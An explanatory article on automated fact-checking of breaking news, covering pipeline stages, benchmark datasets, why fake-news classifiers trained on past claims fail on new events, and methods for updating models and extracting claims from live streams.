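# Automated fact-checking of breaking news and fast-changing online information

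## How automated fact-checking works and what breaking news changes

Automated fact-checking uses software to test factual claims against evidence. A claim is a statement in a post, article or speech that someone could check. The software searches for relevant documents and returns a verdict, usually with a short explanation and links to its sources. The method copies that of organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes, whose journalists can spend hours or days on one claim. Researchers took up the task in earnest in the 2010s because false posts appear much faster than journalists can check them.

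Most of that research used old claims, for which the facts were already known. Nobody has yet established the facts in the first hours of a flood, a shooting or a plane crash, when few reports exist, some are wrong, and the answer may change by the evening.

### The pipeline

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the task into claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification. Verification consists of reaching a verdict and justifying it.

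Claim detection picks out the statements worth checking from a stream of posts or the transcript of a speech, either by giving a yes or no for each statement or by ranking them. The usual test is public interest, which "over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January" passes and "water is wet" fails. A narrower test is whether anyone could find evidence for or against the statement, which rules out "I woke up at 7 am today". Many pipelines also match new claims against those that fact-checkers have already settled. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) describes this step as a way to avoid repeating work. In the first hour of an event, there are seldom any earlier fact-checks to match against.

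Retrieval searches a collection of documents, such as a stored copy of Wikipedia, an archive of web pages or the live web, and returns a short list of passages relevant to the claim. Simple methods rank passages by the words they share with the claim, while newer ones compare numerical representations of meaning. The accuracy of a fact-check depends heavily on this stage. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced the retrieved passages with ones human annotators had marked as correct, and the accuracy of two language models rose by 14 to 22 percentage points across four datasets.

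The verdict stage takes the claim and the passages and returns a label. The justification stage takes the same material, often with the label, and returns a few sentences of explanation. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (2024) distinguishes systems that write the justification before the verdict, after it, together with it or separately from it. A well-written explanation can still misrepresent how the model reached its label.

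*SANCTUARY* (Dharamvaram and Hakak, 2025) describes a complete automated fact-checking system. The system takes a claim, metadata (date, speaker, source address, country) and a set of web articles. One sample claim, dated 19 March 2020, is that several First Nations communities in Canada had closed their borders to avoid COVID-19. A small language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, first writes questions a fact-checker might ask and passages that might answer them. The system uses both as search queries. A word-matching search picks promising chunks of the articles, and a meaning-based search narrows them to at most eight snippets per question. A second language model then reasons over the snippets. The system outputs a verdict ("supported" for the sample claim), the questions with their evidence and sources, and a justification. The process takes about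 32 seconds per claim.

Some newer systems merge the stages and let the model that gives the verdict request further searches, but distinguishing the stages is still useful for finding faults. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. Retrieval found the sentence that contradicts the claim, and the model concluded "refuted" in its written reasoning but entered "supported" in the verdict field. An automatic check then found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". An overall score would record a wrong answer without showing that retrieval had succeeded.

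### Verdicts, memory and scores

Four verdicts are common. *Supported* means that the evidence backs the claim, and *refuted* means that it contradicts the claim. *Conflicting evidence* means that credible sources disagree, though some datasets also use it for claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. *Not enough evidence* means that the available evidence does not settle the claim, so the system abstains from calling it true or false. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because most systems never assess the evidence itself. They only check whether the claim agrees with a source presumed to be trustworthy, such as an encyclopedia or a search engine's top results.

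A language model can also answer without looking up any evidence, using its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. That knowledge stops at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain nothing. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose cutoff was August 2025. Such a model depends on retrieval for anything later. Parametric knowledge can also enter a pipeline unnoticed. SANCTUARY first has the model guess a verdict, excluding "not enough evidence" so that the search has something to look for. If the claim is about an event from this morning, the model has no knowledge of the event to base its guess on.

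When a fact-checking system is tested on old claims, it is hard to tell whether its verdicts come from the evidence it was given or from what the model remembers from training. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o with no evidence gave the right verdict on 53.2% of the claims in the development set of AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims, while a system that combined GPT-4o with stored web pages reached 72.4%. Because 61% of the claims in that set are refuted, a program that always answered "refuted" would have been right more often than GPT-4o without evidence.

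Accuracy, the share of claims with the right verdict, can be high even for a system that gives every claim the most common label, so researchers also report macro-F1. For each label, precision (P) is the share of the system's uses of that label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of claims with that true label that the system labels correctly. The label's F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all labels. On AVeriTeC's test set, where 62% of claims are refuted, always answering "refuted" gives an accuracy of 62%. The F1 is 0.77 for "refuted" and zero for the other three labels, so macro-F1 is 0.19. The gap is smaller with only two labels. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) reports that always choosing the more common label gives 0.679 accuracy and 0.405 macro-F1.

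Real systems show the same gap in milder form. Usmanova and colleagues measured SANCTUARY at 70.9% accuracy and 48.2% macro-F1 on AVeriTeC. Its macro-F1 is lower because it does worse on rare labels, including "not enough evidence". *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports on a competition to check claims that combine images and text, in which every system scored close to zero on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. That is a poor starting point for breaking news, where evidence is usually insufficient.

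### FEVER and AVeriTeC

Two datasets shaped the field, and both hand a system settled evidence.

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built *FEVER*, a set of 185,445 claims, from a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. Annotators took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages, turned them into short claims and altered many of these, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. In a separate round, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and marked the sentences that decided the label. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Checking it requires one sentence from the page on the riots and another from the page on Los Angeles County. The first system that Thorne and colleagues tried got 50.9% of labels right, and 31.9% when it also had to produce the right evidence.

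The task was hard, but the facts did not change. The answer to every supported or refuted claim was already in Wikipedia before anyone tested a system on it. The label "not enough information" meant that Wikipedia contained nothing decisive, whereas in breaking news the first reliable report may not have been published yet.

AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) came closer to journalism, with 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. An annotator read the finished fact-check and rewrote its reasoning as questions and answers, with a web source for each answer. A second annotator, who did not see the article, gave a verdict from those questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the process, and if they differed again, the claim was dropped. The dataset also excludes claims about the future.

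Schlichtkrull and colleagues limited the annotators' search tool to pages from before the claim, but Lu and Setiawan found that 18.8% of the answers they could reliably date were later than the claim. A more serious problem is how the claims and evidence were selected. A journalist had already finished investigating each claim, the annotators started from the sources that journalist had linked, and claims on which annotators kept disagreeing were dropped. Only 6.2% of test claims are labelled "not enough evidence". *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) describes both datasets as offering a clean and complete evidence environment, and Xu and colleagues call the arrangement a "God-view".

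### A constructed example: the dam at Norvik

The following case is invented. The claim is "the dam at Norvik has failed".

| Time | What is public | Right verdict at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | One post with a video | Not enough evidence |
| 09:20 | Twenty copies of the post | Not enough evidence |
| 10:00 | The dam authority says it is checking | Not enough evidence |
| 11:30 | The authority says it opened a spillway, a channel for releasing surplus water, and the dam is intact | Refuted |
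| 08:00 next day | Confirmation of a real breach | Supported |

Twenty copies of one video are still one piece of evidence, so the verdict stays the same at 09:20. A system that counts agreeing posts would by then return "supported". At 11:30, the first system that Schlichtkrull and colleagues built for AVeriTeC would return "conflicting evidence". It used that label whenever it found at least one supporting and one refuting passage, and at Norvik it would find many supporting passages and one refuting passage. "Refuted" is the better verdict because the authority is in a position to know and its account also explains the video. That verdict depends on trusting the authority, which may have its own reasons to calm people down.

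In the last row, the original post stays wrong even after the breach because the dam was standing when it was written, but the same six words posted at 08:00 the next day are right. A verdict therefore needs to specify both the time the claim is about and the evidence cutoff, which is the latest publication date of evidence that the system may use.

A dataset compiled on the first evening would give the claim one label, "refuted". A system that guessed "refuted" at 09:00 would be marked correct, and one that answered "not enough evidence" would be marked wrong.

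### What changes when the event is hours old

The most obvious change is that evidence is missing. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016) followed 330 rumour threads on Twitter from nine events, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash. When the study ended, 103 of the rumours were still unverified. Where the journalists on the team could identify the post that settled the matter, the median time to resolution was about two hours for true rumours and more than 14 hours for false ones, which fact-checkers most want to catch.

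In LiveFact, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, the correct label for a claim depends on the date of the evidence. It contains 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. With evidence from up to three days before the event, 3,698 claims were labelled "ambiguous", meaning there was not enough evidence. With evidence up to the day of the event, 1,598 were ambiguous, and with evidence up to three days after it, 1,489 were. Most of that drop is unsurprising, since little can be known about an event before it happens, and roughly a third of the claims were ambiguous by design. The time steps are also too coarse for a case like Norvik, where the first four rows of the table fall within a single morning.

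Early reports are also often wrong. Of the 227 rumours in the Twitter study that turned out to be true or false, 68 were false. Zubiaga and colleagues found that news organisations tended to post confident, well-sourced statements, but these often turned out to be unverified and led to false rumours.

Wrong evidence seems to do more damage than missing evidence. Shah gave small language models fact-checking articles as evidence, after removing the sentences that revealed the verdict, and then tampered with the articles. On otherwise intact English articles, Llama 3.1 8B was right 80% of the time. Deleting 40% of the sentences most relevant to the claim lowered that to 55.8%, and altering details in the same proportion lowered it to 22.1%. These results may not hold for larger or newer models, since Llama 3.1 8B is small and dates from 2024. Shah also scored only refuted claims, so the figures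 show how often the model still answered "refuted", which a model that faithfully followed falsified evidence would not do. Fact-checking systems are meant to follow the evidence, so false evidence can mislead them even when they work as intended.

The answer can also change, sometimes only because people know more. Facebook for a time removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory, but allowed them again on 27 May 2021 because the hypothesis had begun to attract serious attention. As Lu and Setiawan put it, the claim never changed, only what was knowable about it. At Norvik, the answer changes because the dam is intact one day and broken the next.

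An update can look like a disagreement between sources. Part of the test set in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) joins the Wikipedia text from before and after an edit and treats the result as conflicting evidence. According to the paper, a substantial share of these conflicts are plausibly updates, for which the later version is right. Attaching a date to the verdict helps. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of news reporting by AI, human raters receive the date of each answer and judge time-sensitive claims by the information available on that date.

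Finally, a fact-check is less useful when it comes late. The best measurements come from Community Notes, the programme on X in which users write corrections and a note appears on a post once people with differing views rate it helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared posts that received a note in spring 2023 with similar posts that did not. Notes attached within 1 to 12 hours were associated with 24.9% fewer reposts over the post's life. The reduction was 12.3% for notes that took 12 to 23 hours, 4.3% for 23 to 47 hours, and 0.1% after that. Slaughter and colleagues warn that speed may not explain these differences, since posts that get fast notes may differ in other ways. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a note takes 15 hours on average, by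 which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. In the Twitter study, the burst of reposts for a still-unverified rumour faded in less than 20 minutes.

Software is fast enough for this, since SANCTUARY takes half a minute and could finish well before the first Norvik post had been copied twenty times. But the evidence that could justify a verdict of "refuted" arrives two and a half hours after the first post, however quickly the system runs.

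## Why models trained on past claims fail on new events, and how they are updated

Researchers have built many models to detect false claims from their wording alone, which would avoid the wait for evidence. These models, usually called fake-news or rumour detectors, are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new texts into classes such as "real" and "fake". They often score above 90% on examples held back from their own dataset, but their scores drop on new events, in some tests to the level of guessing.

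The trained parts of an evidence-based pipeline, such as the model that picks out claims, can fail for the same reason, but most measurements of this failure come from detectors that do not look up evidence.

### What a classifier learns from old claims

The text of a claim such as "the dam at Norvik has failed" doesn't show whether it is true, so a classifier trained on such text learns which names, topics and styles happened to accompany false claims at the time. These patterns become unreliable when the next event brings new names and topics. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on.

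*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) attributes most of the failure to the datasets. Their builders collect examples well after the fact, often over a short period and from a few events or publishers. A model trained on such a dataset can score just as well by telling publishers or events apart as by telling truth from falsehood, and telling publishers or events apart is easier.

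A model trained on past claims can fail on new events because it has learned to associate particular names with true or false news. In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) studied Weibo, a Chinese social platform, and measured how often items that mentioned particular people, places and companies were fake. Among items mentioning Donald Trump, 3% of the 29 from 2010 to 2017 were fake, compared with 67% of the 144 from 2018. For Lionel Messi the share rose from none of 8 items to 89% of 95, while for the city of Nanjing it fell from 69% of 158 to 8% of 51. A classifier trained on the earlier years would associate Trump with true news and Nanjing with false news, which Zhu and colleagues call entity bias.

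A small calculation shows how much harm one name can do. Three per cent of 29 is a single item, so in the training years the odds that a Trump item was fake were 1 to 28. Suppose a new post mentions Trump in wording that is eight times as common in fake items as in real ones. (The figure of eight is invented, and the calculation assumes that name and wording are independent within each class.) The odds multiply:

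1/28 × 8 = 8/28, which is a probability of 8/36, or 22%.

The classifier answers "real" because the name outweighs the wording, although the wording was a good guide in both periods. By the 2018 counts, the odds of "fake" were about 2 to 1 before considering the wording and 16 to 1, or 94%, after. If the classifier had ignored the name and started from even odds, the wording would have raised the odds of "fake" to 8 to 1, or 89%.

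Writing style can mislead a classifier in the same way. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined ISOT, a popular dataset in which all 21,417 real articles come from the Reuters news agency and the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Detectors routinely score above 0.98 on it. When Verma removed the subject tags, the agency's name and thousands of duplicate articles, F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981, because the detectors had learned to recognise Reuters' house style, which runs through the whole text. The same detectors did little better than chance on LIAR, a set of short political statements with verdicts from PolitiFact. Given one false and one true statement, they ranked the false one as more suspect 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

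Large language models train on far more varied text, but their performance also depends on when that text was written. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that web text used for training shifts steadily in topic and vocabulary, and that a model's performance falls smoothly as the time gap between its training text and test text grows. Performance falls more when a model is trained on older text and tested on newer text than the reverse.

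### Random and chronological splits

Researchers usually test a classifier on a random part of the dataset and train it on the rest. Posts about the same event then appear in both parts, so the test covers topics the classifier was trained on. With a chronological split, they train it on earlier posts and test it on later ones, as in real use.

In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) compared the two methods on four collections of social media posts. One of them, PHEME, comes from rumour research by Zubiaga and colleagues and holds tweets from breaking news events such as the Ottawa shooting. The task was to tell rumours from other posts, which is easier than telling true rumours from false ones. Mu and colleagues used logistic regression on word counts, a simple statistical method, and BERT, a small language model from 2018. They trained both on 70% of each dataset, tuned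 on 10% and tested on 20%. Every split had the same share of rumours. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Dataset | Posts | BERT, random split | BERT, chronological split | Word counts, random split | Word counts, chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 742 | 0.879 | 0.528 | 0.850 | 0.414 |
| Twitter16 | 410 | 0.915 | 0.472 | 0.893 | 0.487 |
| PHEME | 5,802 | 0.848 | 0.757 | 0.809 | 0.635 |
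| Weibo | 4,664 | 0.912 | 0.875 | 0.901 | 0.779 |

Under a chronological split, the detectors did little better than guessing on the two small Twitter datasets, where guessing would score about 0.5. Their scores fell less on the larger datasets.

Near-copies explain a small part of the gap in BERT's accuracy between random and chronological splits. In the random split of Twitter15, 35 of the 149 test posts differed by only two or three words from a post in the training set, and BERT got all 35 right. The chronological split had three such posts. With near-copies excluded, BERT got 102 of 114 posts right (89%) in the random split and 85 of 148 (57%) in the chronological one. Topics shared between the training and test sets probably give the random split a larger advantage, since most rumours on a topic appear within a very short time.

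An even stricter test uses only events that are absent from the training data. When Mu and colleagues trained BERT on all PHEME events but one and tested it on the one left out, macro-F1 was 0.707. *T3SVFND* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of test on FakeSV, a set of about 3,650 short Chinese videos on 738 events. SVFEND, the best earlier detector, classified 81.2% of videos correctly under a chronological split and 78.5% when every test event was new. FANVM, another detector, scored 79.7% and 74.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some fakes circulate for years, so a later video may still concern a familiar event.

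A chronological split can also fail to reveal the problem. On ISOT, Verma found that splitting by date barely lowered the detectors' scores, because Reuters' style was the same in the later articles. Splitting by topic lowered F1 from 0.991 to 0.807. Much of that drop occurred because the test topics had a different share of fake articles, and F1 recovered to 0.943 once Verma evened out the shares. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, scored higher than the simple model on held-back articles from familiar topics (0.999) but much lower on new topics (0.689, with the shares evened out), so testing it only on familiar topics would not have revealed the weakness. Verhoeven and colleagues likewise found that detectors had more trouble with unfamiliar types of publisher than with later years of articles from known publishers.

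A good score under a chronological split shows that a detector can cope with the changes between that dataset's training and test periods. For breaking news, the test set should also contain events, topics and sources that the training set lacks.

### Training a model to ignore the event

The earliest remedies were designed to keep a classifier from learning event-specific patterns. The best known is the Event Adversarial Neural Network (EANN), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2018. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) describes its three parts. A feature extractor turns a post's text and image into a list of numbers, a detector uses those numbers to label the post real or fake, and an event discriminator uses them to predict which event the post is about.

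*Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021) describes the training as a game between the extractor and the discriminator. The discriminator adjusts itself to guess the event better. The extractor adjusts itself to help the detector and hinder the discriminator, which amounts to minimising

detection error − λ × event-guessing error,

where λ sets how much weight the second goal gets. If this works, the remaining features say little about the event and still help to separate real from fake. The training signal is a pair of labels for every old post, its truth and its event. The method needs no data from the new event and no updating.

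EANN's measured benefit on later data is uneven. Zhu and colleagues trained a text-only version on Weibo posts up to 2017 and tested it on posts from 2018. Its macro-F1 was 0.716, against 0.717 for an ordinary neural network. On GossipCop, a dataset of English-language celebrity news, EANN scored 0.793 and the ordinary network 0.773. The setup put EANN at a disadvantage because it had no images and used groupings based on publication year instead of real events.

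Zhu and colleagues aimed at names in particular. Their method, ENDEF, trains two models side by side. One sees only the names in a post and produces a score r_E. The other sees the whole post and produces a score r_P. During training, the combined prediction is

ŷ = σ(α r_P + (1 − α) r_E),

where σ converts a score into a probability and α balances the two models. The names-only model also has to predict the label by itself, so it absorbs as much of the entity bias as it can. In the Trump example, it would learn the low odds of 1 to 28, and the whole-post model would have less reason to learn them too. Once training is over, ENDEF discards the names-only model and predicts with σ(r_P). The program also deletes or masks random words and names in the training posts, so that the detector cannot rely on any one of them.

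ENDEF needs old labelled posts and software that recognises names. It raised the macro-F1 of five different detectors by 0.011 to 0.026 on the 2018 Weibo posts, and by 0.001 to 0.011 on GossipCop. In a test on a working online system, the relative improvements ranged from 0.6% to 2.6%. These gains are small compared with the losses in the table above, probably because topics and wording also introduce bias. Masking names can also be used to check whether a language model has memorised how an old story ended.

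*Evolving to the Future* (2024) extends the idea from names to whole events. It averages the representations of all posts about an event and trains a separate predictor on that average, so the predictor can learn only how the event as a whole relates to the label.

Ignoring the event also discards information. A detector could learn a good deal about the other posts from a new event if a few had been checked, but *Multimodal Emergent Fake News Detection via Meta Neural Process Networks* (2021) points out that EANN cannot use those checked posts.

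### Adapting to new posts without labels

Posts about a new event arrive long before anyone has checked them. Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on those unlabelled posts just before it classifies them.

T3SVFND, a method by Zhang and colleagues, adapts to new events with a fill-in-the-blank task. During initial training, the model learns both to label videos as real or fake and to restore hidden words in the title and on-screen text using the sound and images. Hiding 15% of the words gave the best results. When videos of a new event arrive, the program hides some of their words and trains the model to restore them. This needs no labels because the hidden words serve as the answers. The update changes the part of the model that combines text, sound and images, but not the part that decides between real and fake.

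This step raised the model's accuracy on unseen events from 77.6%, slightly below SVFEND's 78.5%, to 80.9%. It requires a round of training for each new batch, and the system needs a supply of videos about the event before it can start. GPT-4 scored 76.8% from the title and on-screen text alone, with no training on the dataset. That score may overstate its ability on fresh news, since the events date from 2022 or earlier and some may have appeared in its training data.

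Lang, Hong and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Nip Rumors in the Bud*. They trained a detector on one video dataset and ran it on another from a different platform, period or language, without access to the original training videos. Their method, RADAR, relies on the observation that a detector's confidence varies across videos of a new event, and that its more confident predictions are more often right.

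RADAR measures confidence by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each label. If the model gives 50% to "fake" and 50% to "real", the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two labels. At 95% and 5% it is 0.20. For each incoming video, RADAR then takes these steps:

1. It searches a store of recent videos for the 4 to 12 most similar in images, text and sound.
2. It keeps only those with entropy below a threshold, which Lang and colleagues set between 0.24 and 0.6.
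3. It shifts the model's representation of the new video towards those of the confident neighbours.
4. It gives the video a provisional label, half from the model's own prediction and half from the predictions for the neighbours.
5. It trains the last layers of the model on these provisional labels and then makes the final prediction.

Lang and colleagues tested six pairings of three datasets, feeding in videos in small batches that approximated single events. Averaged over the six, accuracy rose from 60.6% without adaptation to 64.1% with RADAR, and macro-F1 from 0.535 to 0.631. The larger gain in macro-F1 means the unadapted model neglected one of the two labels. RADAR needs no human labels, only computing time and a store of recent videos. It was still wrong on more than a third of the videos, too many to publish its verdicts unchecked.

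### Learning from a few labels per event

Continual learning updates a model with each new event while trying to preserve what it learned from earlier ones. *Lifelong Evolution* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a large language model (Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters) and a small one (RoBERTa). The large model can reason about unfamiliar material, and the small one takes little compute to retrain.

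For each event, people label the 10% of posts that least resemble the labelled posts already stored. The system then updates the large model by knowledge editing, which inserts new information by changing a small part of a model's weights. It adds a small block of weights for the event, trains that block on the labelled posts and on Wikipedia facts about the people and places they mention, and freezes the blocks for earlier events. A routing component selects which blocks to use for each new post.

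The edited large model writes a short rationale for each post. The small model learns from the labelled posts, the Wikipedia facts and these rationales. The system also stores up to 400 posts from earlier events, and the small model trains again on some of them, a method called replay. An extra penalty keeps its answers on those posts close to the previous version's.

Both models then classify the remaining posts. When they agree and the small model is at least 85% confident, the system takes their answer as correct and trains on it. People label the least certain posts, and the cycle runs three times.

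On five PHEME events in date order, this combined approach averaged 84.3% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for RoBERTa alone, 80.7% for EANN and 81.7% for the best of the other methods. On Twitter16 it averaged 91.5%, and RoBERTa averaged 81.4%. The approach used labels for a fifth of the posts in each event, which was about 240 posts for the 2014 Sydney siege. With labels for only 5%, its accuracy fell to 79.2% on PHEME and 81.5% on Twitter16.

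The PHEME figures are probably less informative about falsehood than the labels "real" and "fake" suggest. There are 5,802 posts, the same number that Mu and colleagues used with the labels "rumour" and "non-rumour". Zhou and colleagues appear to have counted rumours as fake, although most of the resolved PHEME rumours turned out to be true. The system also selected posts to label from the full set for each event, which is complete only after the event ends.

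Knowledge editing is a prominent part of the design, but it raised accuracy less than adding examples to the prompt did. With no examples in its prompt, the large model was right on 44.2% of PHEME posts before editing and 45.3% after. Putting eight similar labelled posts in the unedited model's prompt raised accuracy from 44.2% to 65.9%, and editing then added another 4.3 points. For a team that already has some checked posts, looking up similar ones and putting them in the prompt is the simpler first step.

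### Continued pretraining on newer text

The methods so far adjust a detector. Continued pretraining instead updates a language model's general knowledge by training it further to predict the next word, as in its original training, but on text published after its knowledge cutoff. Nobody has to label this text, because the word that actually comes next serves as the correct answer.

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, did this with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new text came from FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages, and mostly dated from March 2024 to mid-2025. They tested each model on Daily Oracle, a set of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions made from each day's news.

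Five of the six models improved on questions about events after the original cutoff, and the average gain in macro-F1 was 0.043. OLMo 2 7B gained 0.09 and Gemma 3 1B gained 0.07, while the smallest Llama model got slightly worse. The models already trained on the most text relative to their size generally gained the least.

A further test by Öncel and colleagues is closer to the situation of breaking news. They wrote questions from articles published after their newest training text, so that no article about the events could be in it. Again, five of the six models improved, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. This gain is modest relative to the noise, since repeating the training of two models shifted their scores on post-cutoff questions by 0.012 and 0.015. It also does not measure improvement in fact-checking breaking news, because these were forecasting-style questions. The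 models saw no evidence and had to judge what was likely, given newer background knowledge.

Updating a model this way takes a moderate amount of computing power for an organisation that runs its own models. Each training run used one machine with eight high-end graphics processors. A carefully filtered set of 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) worked nearly as well as a looser set of 40 billion. In the two models that Öncel and colleagues tracked, performance levelled off within the first third of training. Average scores on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original scores. The largest drop on any one test was 0.06, on a test of common sense.

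Öncel and colleagues recommend continued pretraining before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. An organisation that follows this advice has to repeat the instruction tuning after every update. Both models they tested retained the new knowledge after instruction tuning, but further training on human preferences slightly reduced the gain in one.

### How updating goes wrong

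Self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, can turn a few mistakes into many. Tent and SAR, two general methods of test-time adaptation, train a model to become more confident on new data. This works if the model's initial predictions are mostly right and the batch contains a fair mix of labels. News events rarely have such a mix. In FVC, one of the three video datasets in the RADAR study, 98.4% of events have at least four times as many videos with one label as with the other.

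Lang and colleagues tested a detector trained on FakeSV on videos from FVC, fed in event by event. Adapting the detector with SAR lowered its accuracy from 63.9% to 41.2%. About 41% of FVC videos are real, so the adapted detector was probably labelling almost every video real. A similar failure occurred when they removed the neighbours from RADAR's labelling step and let the detector learn from its own answers. In one pairing, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 50.0%, below the 57.8% it reached with no self-training.

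Requiring two models to agree reduces the danger but does not remove it. In Zhou and colleagues' system, the small model's accuracy on one Twitter16 event rose from 80.2% in the first round to 88.1% in the third. It then fell to 86.1% after two more rounds, as the system began to accept doubtful posts as training examples. To stop at the right round, a team needs correctly labelled posts to measure accuracy against, which it does not have early in an event.

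Updating a model also erases some of what it had learned. This matters because old rumours return, and a detector that has adapted to posts about a current flood may be worse at spotting a recycled video of last year's. Replaying some old posts during training helps. Zhou and colleagues' system stored only 400 old posts and scored 82.5% across all five PHEME events at the end of training. ARG, an earlier method, retrained on all the old data each time and scored 83.2%, so full retraining remains a good option where it is practical.

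Average scores can hide this loss. Öncel and colleagues compared individual answers before and after continued pretraining. On true-or-false questions about events after its cutoff, OLMo 2 7B changed 25.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.1% from right to wrong, a net gain of 12.2 percentage points. Across 191 such comparisons, models lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each one gained. After an update, a fact-checking service would therefore get some verdicts wrong that it had previously got right, even though its average score had improved.

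The hardest limit is the shortage of correct labels in the first hours. In the study by Zubiaga and colleagues, false rumours typically took more than half a day to resolve. In LiveFact, the benchmark of Xu and colleagues, most claims were "ambiguous" on the earliest evidence in both the November and December 2025 editions. A detector trained on such early labels would mostly learn to answer "not enough evidence". That answer may be right in the first hour, but the detector would not learn which claims are false.

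Early labels are a biased sample. The easiest claims are settled first, and in the data from Zubiaga and colleagues, claims settled early are more often true. A detector trained on these early labels could learn that posts about the event are generally reliable, just as false ones are spreading.

### When to retrain and when to search

Retraining is useful when the kind of material a system receives changes. A move to a new platform or language, a new style of post, or a lasting topic such as a war or an epidemic can make an old claim detector or verdict model unreliable. Such changes last for weeks or months, which leaves time to collect labels and test the retrained model. The test should include the newest settled claims, some events that are absent from the training data, and a sample of old claims to check whether the model has become worse at handling them. It also helps to keep the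 update separate from the original weights, so that the operator can remove it if it makes the system worse. LoRA does this by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. Öncel and colleagues found that it worked as well as changing the whole model in the two models they tried.

When individual facts change, models need retrieval. The clearest evidence comes from law. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote 312 questions about German statutes that had changed over time. In one, a tenant emails an objection to a notice of termination in February 2025. The objection is valid only because the law stopped requiring a signed letter on 1 January. Language models answering from what they learned in training often applied the old rule. Giving them the version of the statute in force on the relevant date improved their answers substantially. Ordinary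 web search helped less consistently, and on questions about older cases it led models to apply newer rules. Law is an easier setting than breaking news because a statute has one official text and a known starting date.

A model's age matters even when it can use retrieval. Öncel and colleagues cite earlier work with Daily Oracle in which language models became less accurate on newer questions despite being able to retrieve articles. An out-of-date model may search for the wrong thing or misinterpret what it finds, for instance because it still treats a former minister as the current one. It makes sense to update the model on a slow schedule, after events have settled, and to rely on live search between updates.

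Retraining a model helps little during the event itself. Until the dam authority at Norvik makes its statement, there is nothing reliable to train on, and afterwards a search can give the model that statement within seconds.

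## Finding the claims to check in a live stream

A system needs a claim to check before it can search for the dam authority's statement. A live stream consists of posts that repeat each other, mix facts with opinions and leave out places and dates. The first step is to turn these posts into a short queue of claims, each worded so that someone who never saw the original post could check it.

### Extracting claims and adding context

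Many current systems prompt a language model to list the factual statements in a text. The model would split "The dam at Norvik has failed and two villages are under water" into two claims, because they may deserve different verdicts. Researchers call these atomic claims because each states a single checkable piece of information.

Duong and Do (2026), in *Social news factuality verification using large language models*, used GPT-4 to extract claims from Vietnamese social media news. In 200 posts that two people also annotated by hand, 89.7% of GPT-4's claims were correct, and it found 87.5% of the claims the annotators found. In 42% of the errors, GPT-4 kept the main claim but lost a detail such as a date or number. Another 28% were single statements split into overlapping claims, 18% were opinions, and 12% were too vague to identify who or what they concerned. Losing a date is especially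 harmful in breaking news, where the right verdict depends on what time the claim refers to.

Splitting posts into claims also seems to improve the verdicts. GPT-4's F1 was 69.8% when it compared whole posts with trusted news about the same event, and 92.1% when it extracted the claims first and judged each one. The comparison favours splitting somewhat, because the annotators had also labelled each post by judging its claims one by one.

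An extracted claim often lacks details of who, where and when. LiveFC, a live-audio system described below, prompts a model to make each sentence self-contained by replacing pronouns and vague dates with what they refer to. A copy of the Norvik post that says only "it's gone" would become "the dam at Norvik has failed", with the post's date and time added.

Rewriting a claim can also introduce errors. *CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) describes a live checker for spoken claims about traffic law and allergies. The checker works from the raw transcript because a rewriting model can change a claim before anyone checks it. If the model fills in the wrong town, for example, the system will check a claim that nobody made. It is safer to store the original words beside the rewritten claim and leave unknown details blank.

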